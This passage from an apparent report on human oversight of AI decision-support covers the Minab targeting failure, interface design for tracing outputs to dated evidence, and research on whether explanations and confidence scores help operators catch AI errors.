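The institutional account is the most convincing of these because it explains failures that the others do not. Overreliance on Maven would explain why staff did not check for an old record, but not why the record was old, why nobody acted on the 2019 remark, or why commanders passed over a warning. The interface still matters, because the institution also chose what its operators would see when they approved a target.

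### What a display could have shown

Maven could have shown the date the site was classified as military next to the recommendation. Any warning the database had attached to the entry could have appeared in every later list and summary. If no software had checked the age of the intelligence, a note to that effect would have made clear that the missing warning did not mean the intelligence was current.

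An age warning alone might not have singled out Minab, since many entries were old. If, to use invented numbers, 400 of 1,000 targets carried a warning and an analyst needed fifteen minutes to compare old and new images of each, checking them all would take 100 hours. Targeting experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomalies to a person. If that comparison found schools, clinics or similar places at twenty of the 400 sites, analysts could check those first, in five hours.

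Minab would probably have been among them, because the school was on the map. The method would miss a school that no public map shows, and an enemy could label a base as a school to protect it. A match is therefore a reason for a person to look again, and the lack of a match is weak evidence that a site is military.

The display could also have shown the 2013 image beside the one from December 2025. A reviewer would then have seen a single compound in the first image and a separate yard with children in the second.

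A better display could not have fixed other failures. Maven could not have shown the analyst's 2019 remark unless someone had connected it to the tool that held the remark. A more prominent warning might have made some commanders hesitate, and the software could have required them to write down a reason for going ahead, but officers under orders to produce targets quickly can write "operational necessity" every time. An interface also could not have replaced the people who were supposed to do the checking. The Pentagon had cut its civilian harm teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one, so a button for sending doubtful targets to that team would have sent them all to the same person.

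## How can an operator get from an output to the evidence behind it?

Anyone who doubted the Minab entry needed to know when somebody had last confirmed that the site was military. Busy operators are less likely to check that date if they have to search another system for it than if the interface puts it one click away.

### The questions operators ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what their users wanted to know. As a prompt they used a question bank, a list of typical questions that existing explanation methods could answer. It has nine categories:

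- input: what data the developers trained the model on
- output: what the result covers and how to use it
- performance: how accurate the model is
- how: how the model works overall
- why: the reason for this result
- why not: the reason a different result did not come out
- what if: the result if some fact were different
- how to be that: the smallest change that would give a different result
- how to still be this: the changes that would leave the result as it is

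The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the question bank covered 124 of them. Some of the others were about how users could change the system or what its terms meant. The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" questions highest, because users ask them when a result is surprising. Available tools answered "why" much better than "why not". In one sales forecast, the software could identify a boot cut as the reason a garment would not sell, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

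Performance repeatedly ranked last, which is surprising because users depend on the system being right. The designers thought a bare accuracy figure was hard to interpret and might not hold for the user's own data. Users needed to know whether the model was good enough for the job at hand. "How often is it wrong here?" is therefore a better question for the coastguard officer than "How accurate is it?"

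These are designers' impressions of their users, all from one company. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) asked users directly. Nine doctors and research nurses gave 54 questions they would want answered by a planned system that predicts events such as unplanned hospital admissions. One participant asked whether a patient was at risk because they had not taken a drug as prescribed. She also wanted to know which medical conditions the patients in the training data had, so that she could judge when to rely on her own experience instead.

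The question bank does not cover object records. Its input category covers training data, but the error in Minab was in the data about one site. Even a complete account of how a model was trained would not have exposed it. The table below therefore adds questions about the record itself.

| The officer's question | Category in the question bank | Tool that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What is this based on, and how old is that? | None | Links to dated source records |
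| Why is this ship suspicious? | Why | Layered drill-down, raw data side by side |
| Why this ship and not that one? | Why not | A similar case with a different result |
| What would change the result? | What if, how to be that, how to still be this | What-if controls |
| How often is it wrong here? | Performance | Similar past cases with known outcomes |
| This entry is wrong. What now? | None | Correcting the input and running the model again |

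### Tools for tracing and testing an output

A source link takes the operator from an output to the data behind it. To support these links, the platform has to store provenance with every output: which records went in, which version of each, which model ran and when. Clicking "probable cargo transfer" would then open the 01:05 satellite image and the match that tied one of the hulls to the ship.

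Many outputs rest on other outputs, so the links have to continue until they reach an observation or a named person. A trail that stops at "risk model score" has not reached any evidence. Each link should also open the data as they stood when the model ran, with a notice if they have changed since. Otherwise the operator may compare a conclusion from midnight with data from two o'clock and wrongly decide that the model's evidence contradicts or supports it.

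Layered drill-down presents the evidence in increasing detail. The first layer might show the label, its date and the strongest fact for and against it, such as "silent since 23:40" and "steady at 12 knots". One click opens the list of sources and another opens the raw data. The first layer should include the fact against the label, because an officer who sees only grounds for suspicion has little reason to click further.

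Raw data are most useful when the operator can compare them directly. The platform could show the satellite image beside the radar picture from the same minute, at the same scale, and let the officer hide the box that the model drew around the hulls. The officer could then see the 17-mile gap between the radar contact and the hulls without calculating it.

Similar past cases can show how often the system is wrong in these waters, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the model flagged 40 ships for the same reasons last year, and patrols inspected 12 of them and found smuggling on three. The display should show smuggling on three of the 12 inspected ships and mark the other 28 as unknown. The rate among all flagged ships may be lower than three in 12, since patrols probably inspected the most suspicious ones.

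Liao and colleagues suggest explaining why a model gave a result by showing similar cases with the same predicted result. To explain what would change the result, they suggest showing cases that differ only slightly but came out differently. Showing only the first kind would make almost any output look well supported, so the officer should see both.

What-if controls let the operator change an input value and see how the output changes. If shortening the AIS gap from 150 minutes to 20 drops the score from 0.87 to 0.30, the officer learns that the flag depends mostly on the gap. On a night of heavy GPS interference, that is a good reason to doubt the flag. Trial values must stay out of the object record, where a colleague could mistake them for real data.

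The participant in the hospital study also asked what she could change in a patient's care to reduce the risk. A what-if control can't reliably answer that question, because it shows what would change the prediction, which may differ from what would help the patient. For example, if a model has learned that people on many medicines often end up in hospital, deleting a medicine from the list lowers the risk score, but stopping that medicine could make the patient worse.

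Correcting an input differs from trying one out because other people will rely on the correction as a claim about the world. One designer interviewed by Liao and colleagues described users who wanted to tell the system that their project was in a different phase from the one it assumed. In the vessel case, once the officer has separated the hull from the ship, the screen should show the old and new results together. The platform should also record who made the change and why. Without that record, an officer could adjust the inputs until the output matched a decision already made.

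### When does a check pay?

All these tools take time to use. A check is worth making when

**p × d × L > c**

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the verification cost.

In an invented example, the officer sends the patrol boat to every flagged ship unless a check reveals an error, and each wasted trip takes four hours. A minute of the officer's time counts the same as a minute of the boat's. As in the earlier example, five flags in 100 are wrong. At first, each check requires searching three separate systems, takes ten minutes and finds half the errors. A redesign then puts the dated evidence side by side, so a check takes two minutes and finds 80 percent of the errors.

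| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the check finds it (d) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Loss avoided (L) | 240 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Expected benefit (p × d × L) | 6 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| Cost of the check (c) | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Net result per flag | 4 minutes lost | 7.6 minutes gained |
| Error rate above which checking pays | 8.3 percent | 1.0 percent |

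Before the redesign, it is sensible for an officer to save time by accepting every flag unchecked, and a reminder to be more careful would not change that. The last row comes from dividing c by d × L, and it shows how reliable a system has to be before checking stops being worthwhile. The slow check wastes time on any system that is right more than about 92% of the time, but the quick check is still worthwhile at 98%.

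The chance of error also varies from record to record. If the display shows that two sources conflict, the chance that this flag is wrong might be 40 percent. Even the slow check, which takes ten minutes, then has an expected benefit of 48 minutes. Showing conflicts can therefore improve checking as much as a faster tool, because the officer can see which records to spend time on.

The formula leaves out the harm a check can do when the evidence is easy to open but also easy to misread. Suppose the quick check wrongly persuades the officer to ignore 2 percent of the correct flags, and each missed smuggler counts as a loss of 600 minutes. The expected loss is then 0.95 × 0.02 × 600, or 11.4 minutes per flag, which is more than the check gains, so the officer would be better off with no evidence.

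In Minab the loss was so large that almost any check would have been worth doing. The formula describes what is worthwhile for everyone affected, but the person deciding whether to check may see only part of the loss and all of the delay. There may also be too little time for every worthwhile check, in which case it makes sense to start with the outputs that have the highest expected benefit per minute of checking.

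### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in roughly this way. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, which some researchers blamed on cognitive biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had not made checking much easier than doing the task from scratch.

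In five studies, 731 people recruited online saw a maze with four possible exits and had to name the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route. When the AI was wrong, that route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. The studies measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

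The first study varied the size of the maze. A highlighted route made no difference to overreliance on 10 by 10 grids and no clear difference on 25 by 25 grids. On 50 by 50 grids, which were hard to solve unaided, the highlighted route reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.

The second study gave some participants the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"). Overreliance was higher with the written route than with the highlighted one on both medium and large mazes. In a further analysis, the written route did no better than no explanation. Both versions contained the same information, so the difference came from the effort of using it. This suggests that an object record should show the radar track drawn on the chart rather than describe it in a paragraph.

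Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors as obvious as they could by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. The result is encouraging, but the group was too small to give a precise estimate.

The fourth study varied the reward instead of the effort required. Participants overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the fifth, participants could pay for an explanation out of their reward. They paid more for explanations of harder mazes, and more for highlighted routes than for written explanations.

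The AI was simulated, so its age does not weaken these results, but the setting limits them. Online workers solved puzzles for small sums, and every wrong answer came with an explanation that contained a visible error. A real model may give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. The studies are good evidence that people check more when checking takes less effort, provided that the check can reveal the mistake.

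### Which outputs can an operator verify?

Fok and Weld's central argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) is that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their view, whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant to this purpose.

In computer science, some problems are slow to solve but have answers that are easy to check. Working out whether a network can be coloured with three colours, so that no two connected points match, can take a very long time. Checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection for a matching pair. Similarly, a highlighted route through a maze is easier to check than to find. When the AI does the slow search and the person does the quick check, the pair can outperform either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

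Checking the evidence can show that it doesn't support an output without showing that the output is wrong. If a route passes through a wall, that route is wrong, but there may still be another way out. Likewise, the coastguard officer can rule out that the hull in the image was the radar contact, but the flagged ship may still have met another vessel.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did equally well when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score.

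The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations by whether they allow verification after the results were known. A sceptic could sort some of them differently. The maze studies help because they directly varied how hard it was to check.

The theory gives designers a reason to break a verdict into claims that an operator can check. An officer can verify that the ship went silent at 23:40, that the radar contact kept a steady speed, and that the image shows two hulls, but nobody can verify "suspicious, 0.87". The officer still has to judge the crew's intentions, but can base that judgement on verified facts.

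Child welfare is a harder case because the output is often a prediction about a family's future. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, worked with screeners who use such predictions to assess reports about children. They found that screeners could distrust the model, struggle to reconcile its predictions with their own judgement, and worry about reducing a complicated situation to a single number. Their tool, Sibyl, made it easier to read and explore local factor contributions, which show how strongly each fact about a case raised or lowered its score.

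By Fok and Weld's standard, such a display does not let a screener verify the prediction, because the outcome has not happened yet. But it can help a screener who knows the case spot a bad input, such as when the factor that raised the score most is an earlier report about a different family. Zytek and colleagues used feedback on the tool to draw up design guidelines. That feedback helps identify what screeners need, but it cannot establish that the tool leads to better decisions about children.

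Explanations also have uses other than verification. A designer of supply chain software told Liao and colleagues that the reason for a predicted delay determines what to do next, since nothing will help against a storm but a phone call may fix a smaller problem. A user may fully accept the prediction and still need the explanation. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument, which covers only whether explanations help people decide single cases more accurately or with less effort. Designers have to know which purpose an explanation panel serves, because one that helps users plan the next step may be useless for catching an error.

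### Will operators open the evidence?

In the maze studies, the route was drawn on the maze itself, so participants did not have to ask for it. Putting evidence behind a click adds a step that those studies did not test. Some of the designers Liao and colleagues interviewed at IBM doubted that doctors would take that step. One could not imagine busy doctors stopping to read about the AI, and another said doctors cared most about keeping their workflow uninterrupted.

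A platform can record which evidence its operators open, but the total is hard to interpret. If officers open the source image for 5 percent of flags, they may be neglecting it or picking out exactly the right 5 percent. Comparing the rate for flags that later proved wrong with the rate for flags that proved right is more informative. If the two rates are the same, officers can't tell from the first layer when to open the image.

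### The FDA's independent-review test

US law includes a form of interrogability. In 2016, Congress exempted clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose current version dates from 29 January.

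To pass the independent-review test, the FDA recommends that developers do four things:

- State what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients.
- Identify the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be.
- Describe in plain language how the method works, what data it rests on and how well it did in clinical studies.
- Show relevant facts about the individual patient with the output, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

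The FDA also wants developers to first show the information most relevant to a decision and to make further detail available. Software that warns of drug interactions should link directly to a trusted, up-to-date source.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the guidance's examples of tools that meet or fail the standard. One acceptable tool suggests follow-up options for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily steps. It shows the date of the measurement and points out limitations such as days without step data. A tool that ranks treatments for depression fails because, although it identifies its inputs clearly, it does not give clinicians the full reports of the studies it relies on or show which studies best match the patient.

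Software that fails the test remains a medical device under FDA oversight, but it is not banned. Software that analyses medical images fails a different criterion, so it remains a device however well its outputs are explained.

The FDA considers a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions automatically fails the agency's criterion on independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency previously discussed this limit under the third criterion, which concerns the kind of recommendation the software gives, and has now moved it to the fourth, which concerns independent review. The agency has still not defined "time-critical". The limit fits better under the fourth criterion, because people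 cannot review evidence they have no time to read. By the same reasoning, a coastguard officer with a few minutes to decide could not independently review a flag whose evidence takes ten minutes to find.

The test is weak because it concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their design meets the criterion, but it does not ask for this in every case. It also lets developers describe the method and its validation in the product's labelling instead of on the screen. A tool could therefore meet much of the standard with a document that few clinicians open while treating a patient.

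## Do explanations help people catch the AI's errors?

The FDA's independent-review test is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Software often presents that basis as an explanation of why the model gave its output. In most experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept an output whether or not it was right. Results are somewhat better in studies with professionals, but even there, little clear evidence shows that explanations help people reject wrong advice.

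### How software explains a prediction

A feature is a single input to a model, such as how long a ship's AIS has been silent. A feature-weight explanation lists how far each feature moved the output up or down. Suppose the coastguard's model simply adds up these contributions. With invented numbers, the calculation for the flagged ship might look like this:

| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value for any ship | −2.25 |
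| AIS silent for 150 minutes (150 × 0.021) | +3.15 |
| Two hulls close together | +1.60 |
| Steady speed on radar | −0.60 |
| Total (x) | +1.90 |

The model turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) = 0.87**

The table correctly describes the calculation, but it would look the same for a real smuggler and an innocent ship with the same inputs. It looks sensible because a smuggler might well go silent for two and a half hours and meet another vessel. Suppose, though, that the captain switched AIS off because of GPS interference, and the hulls are two fishing boats, one of which the platform wrongly matched to the ship. Removing the false match would lower the score to 0.57, and removing the silence as well would lower it to 0.05, but nothing in the table prompts the officer to do either.

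Many models combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so software has to estimate the weights. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple additive model to the results. For a book review, it might delete different words and record how the model's verdict changes. The resulting weights approximate the model's behavior only for cases close to the original.

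Similarly, a heatmap colours the regions of an image that most influenced the output, but it doesn't show how those regions affected it. A heatmap could highlight a shadow on the lung whether the model's diagnosis of pneumonia was right or wrong.

Explanations by example show training cases that influenced the output or that resemble the new case. But the software usually measures resemblance using the model's internal features. If the model has learned to rely on irrelevant features, the retrieved cases will resemble the new one in irrelevant ways.

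A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have changed the result. If the platform flags every ship that scores above 0.5, it would not have flagged this ship if its AIS gap had been 59 minutes. Like a what-if control, this explanation does not show whether the gap has an innocent cause. People seem to like this format. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which counterfactuals beat two other methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those results do not show whether people caught more errors.

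### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person reading it, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. The table for the flagged ship is both plausible and faithful, but the flag is still wrong. A faithful explanation shows the officer the model's real reasons, but those reasons may rest on bad data or a bad rule.

An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is worse, because the operator checks reasons that the model never used. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argues that most explanation methods make a system look more interpretable than it is. People can tell whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but they need a test to tell whether it is faithful. For example, a developer can change the input that supposedly mattered most and see whether the output changes.

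The explanations that should help people catch errors are those that are faithful but implausible. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from a patient's bones, a faithful heatmap will highlight the bones, which should make a doctor suspicious.

### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, many studies had reported that explanations improved the decisions of people working with an AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that when the AI is much more accurate than people, anything that makes people agree with it will look helpful. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, people with the AI 74.6 percent, and the AI alone 87.0 percent, so the decisions would have been more accurate without the people.

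Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Workers earned a bonus for high accuracy, but those judging reviews could not earn it by accepting every AI answer.

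Some workers had no help, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well. The explanation was highlighted words for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions. One version explained only the recommended answer, another also explained the runner-up, and an "adaptive" version explained the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low.

Workers judging beer reviews without help were right 82 percent of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent, better than either the workers or the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88 percent. No kind of explanation significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

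On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made workers more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. But on book reviews, workers did about 5 percent better on the AI's errors with that explanation than without it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these errors were easy to spot, so workers learned to rely on the AI less.

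The adaptive version made workers agree less often with doubtful answers, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. Someone who suspects that an answer is wrong still has to work out the right one.

Some explanations came from a person. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked out a short, convincing phrase for each possible verdict. These explanations were plausible but could not be faithful, since they were unrelated to the model's calculation. Workers tended to rate them as more useful than the software's explanations but did not make significantly better decisions with them. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation helps people make better decisions.

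The language model in that experiment is now very old, but newer studies show much the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The share of wrong advice that people overrode went from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

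If these rates held across 1,000 decisions, explanations would raise accuracy without helping people catch more errors. With explanations, people would accept about 560 of the 750 correct recommendations instead of 524, but catch 94 of the 250 wrong ones instead of 100. Overall, they would get about 30 more decisions right. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its explanations improve decisions, and an operator could wrongly take that to mean they protect against the AI's mistakes.

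Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate assessments based on the car's photos and on its specifications. The AI was no more accurate when the two assessments agreed, but in those cases showing them reduced how often participants overrode wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. Both assessments came from the same model, so their agreement was weak support for the advice. Similarly, if one model analyzes both the satellite image and the radar track, the object record should not present the two results as independent evidence.

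### Clinicians and the biased models

In a study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan directly tested explanations that are faithful but implausible. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with an AI model's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

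Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately biased others. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

Clinicians working without AI were right 73 percent of the time. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

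| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, which was not a significant improvement. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the flaw was obvious, because these heatmaps highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness. The researchers had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

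Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to communicate. That seems right, because to use the heatmap as a warning, a clinician has to know that the bright areas drove the prediction, recognise that those areas are irrelevant, and conclude that they should disregard the diagnosis. A clinician who thinks the bright areas show roughly where the AI analysed the X-ray may miss the warning.

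The study was an online survey, so clinicians could not examine a patient or consult a real colleague. But they were working in their own field, and the explanations contained a visible sign of the fault.

### Were the tests fair?

Defenders of explanations can object that these experiments used artificial tasks, poor explanations and the wrong participants. Participants who spent 17 seconds reading a beer review, for example, had little specialist knowledge to test an explanation against. Bansal and colleagues concede much of this, warning that their results may not carry over to expert users in high-stakes fields and that other ways of presenting explanations might work better.

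Expertise may also change which errors matter. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research in which experts tend to rely too little on AI advice and novices too much. An explanation that simply encourages agreement could help a doctor who rejects too many of the AI's correct diagnoses, but it would be harmful if the AI were less accurate than the doctor.

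Some of the better evidence for explanations comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested software that marked regions of a skin image and described them in terms dermatologists already use. The 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9 percent with predictions alone and 82.7 percent with explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

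This gain is significant, but the dermatologists were seeing the same images for the second time when the explanations appeared, so familiarity may have contributed. The gain was not significant among the 25 people who used a dedicated eye-tracking device. In the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, dermatologists disagreed with the software 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them, so some of the gain may come from agreeing more often with a fairly accurate model.

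Heatmaps helped neurosurgeons less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain.

The largest benefit among these studies was in radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists had no AI, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

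Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. Their data support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in 30.4 percent of cases with the reasoning, but followed a wrong top diagnosis 63 to 80 percent of the time with the list. The data support it much less when the reasoning is compared with the bare diagnosis, where radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in 25.0 or 30.6 percent of cases, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. The reasoning more clearly increased how often they followed correct diagnoses.

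The AI was also right slightly more often when it produced step-by-step reasoning, on 80 percent of cases instead of 75. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness, radiologists still did better with the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning may well help, but this experiment doesn't show that it helps radiologists catch more of the AI's errors than a diagnosis alone.

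Some studies cannot show whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice, so accepting all of it was the best strategy.

### What do experts look at when the AI is wrong?

Doctors can catch dangerous advice, at least when it is extreme. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients with sepsis, then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

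The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92 percent if it includes requests for help from a senior colleague.

This result is much better than the one with Jabbour's biased models, but the explanations may not be the reason. Every doctor saw them, so there is no comparison group without explanations. The doctors had also chosen their own doses beforehand, which made an extreme recommendation easy to recognise.

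Eye-tracking data from 19 of these doctors are consistent with this (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*). The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They did not look at the explanations significantly more often, although the sample was too small to rule out an effect. The doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

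A more promising design prompts people to check the evidence themselves. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI was wrong on six of the 24 images. Half of the participants could open a card with instructions on which region to inspect and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card added no heatmap, confidence score or further diagnosis.

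When the AI was wrong, participants with access to the card looked back and forth between its answer and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the X-ray. The study mainly measured eye movements, so this is evidence that people checked more, but not yet that they made better diagnoses. It does fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. On the ship's record, a source link behind "two hulls close together, +1.60" would serve the same purpose.

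Explanations can also help people find a model's faults before operators use it. Bansal and colleagues cite a hospital model whose rules people could read. Medical experts saw that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia, and suspected a spurious correlation. A reviewer with a hundred heatmaps from patients over 80 might notice that they always highlight the bones. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment each saw only six cases with AI predictions, which gave them little chance to spot such a pattern.

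## How should the system show that it may be wrong?

In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did about as well as those who also got an explanation. A confidence figure is also much quicker to read than an explanation. But "0.87" helps the coastguard officer only if it matches how often the model is right and if the officer can act on the remaining doubt.

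### Where the doubt comes from

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from unpredictability in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Separating three causes of doubt is more useful to the officer, because each calls for a different response.

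The system may be wrong because the data is noisy. A blurred satellite image may not show whether two hulls are touching, however many blurred images the model trained on. A sharper image could show this, so the display should let the user request one.

A model may be wrong because a case is unlike those it learned from. If smugglers start using a type of barge that is missing from the training data, a classifier still has to choose among the labels it has, and it can give one of them a high score. Tomsett and colleagues describe a military example in which a model that identifies enemy vehicles receives an image of one with new camouflage. A system that can measure how far the image lies from its training data can warn the analyst not to trust the label. An explanation without that warning could mislead, because the features it highlights may mean nothing for such an image. It would therefore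 be better to withhold the score than to lower it slightly. Measuring this kind of uncertainty reliably was still an open problem in 2020.

Sometimes no data can settle the question. If a crew have not yet decided whether to land their cargo at dawn, another image will not help, and an officer who waits for one loses time. The screen could show the odds of a landing, with a note that more data will not make that estimate more accurate.

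A score of 0.5 can come from any of these causes, so the cause should appear next to the number.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if events happen about as often as the probabilities it gives them (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*). Suppose the coastguard checks 200 past outputs marked 90 percent certain and finds that 150, or 75 percent, were right. The display overstated their certainty by 15 percentage points.

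A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck with 200 outputs, but it could easily be luck with only ten, since a perfectly calibrated model would get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

Developers often summarise such gaps in one figure, the expected calibration error, which is their average weighted by the number of outputs at each confidence level. Suppose the coastguard also has 300 outputs marked 60 percent, of which 180 were right. The gap at that level is zero, so the average is (200 × 15 + 300 × 0) / 500, or 6 points. This understates the gap for the outputs the officer will probably act on most, those marked 90 percent, where it is 15 points.

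Many neural networks give each possible label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. They look like probabilities, but they may not match how often the model is right. Developers can correct them using past cases with known outcomes. For example, if the model was right in 75 percent of the cases it scored at 90 percent, the system can display 75 percent instead. This correction requires outcomes that someone can check, so it works for a label like "smuggling" but not for "suspicious".

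To be useful, a calibrated score also has to discriminate, meaning that ships that are smuggling should usually get higher scores than innocent ones. If 30 percent of flagged ships are smuggling, a model that gives every one of them 30 percent is perfectly calibrated but does not help the officer choose between them.

### How high must the probability be?

Let p be the probability that the ship is smuggling, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed smuggler. Sending the boat has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the trip is wasted only if the ship is innocent. Staying in port has an expected cost of p × M. Sending the boat is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

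**p > F / (F + M)**

In the earlier example, an unnecessary trip wastes 240 minutes, and missing a smuggler is treated as equal to losing 600. The officer should therefore send the boat if the probability that the ship is a smuggler is above 240 / 840, or about 0.29. If the ship's score of 0.87 is a calibrated probability, the officer should send the boat. Removing the wrongly matched hull lowers the score to 0.57, and the officer should still send it, even though the ship is only slightly more likely than not to be a smuggler. If the silent transponder also has an innocent explanation, the score drops to 0.05 and the boat should stay.

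The threshold changes with the situation. On a night when the station's only boat may have to rescue someone, a false alarm might lose 2,400 minutes, which raises the threshold to 80 percent. An officer who sees an output marked 90 percent would then send the boat, even though the true rate is 75 percent and it should stay. With the threshold at 29 percent, the same 15-point overstatement would not have changed the decision.

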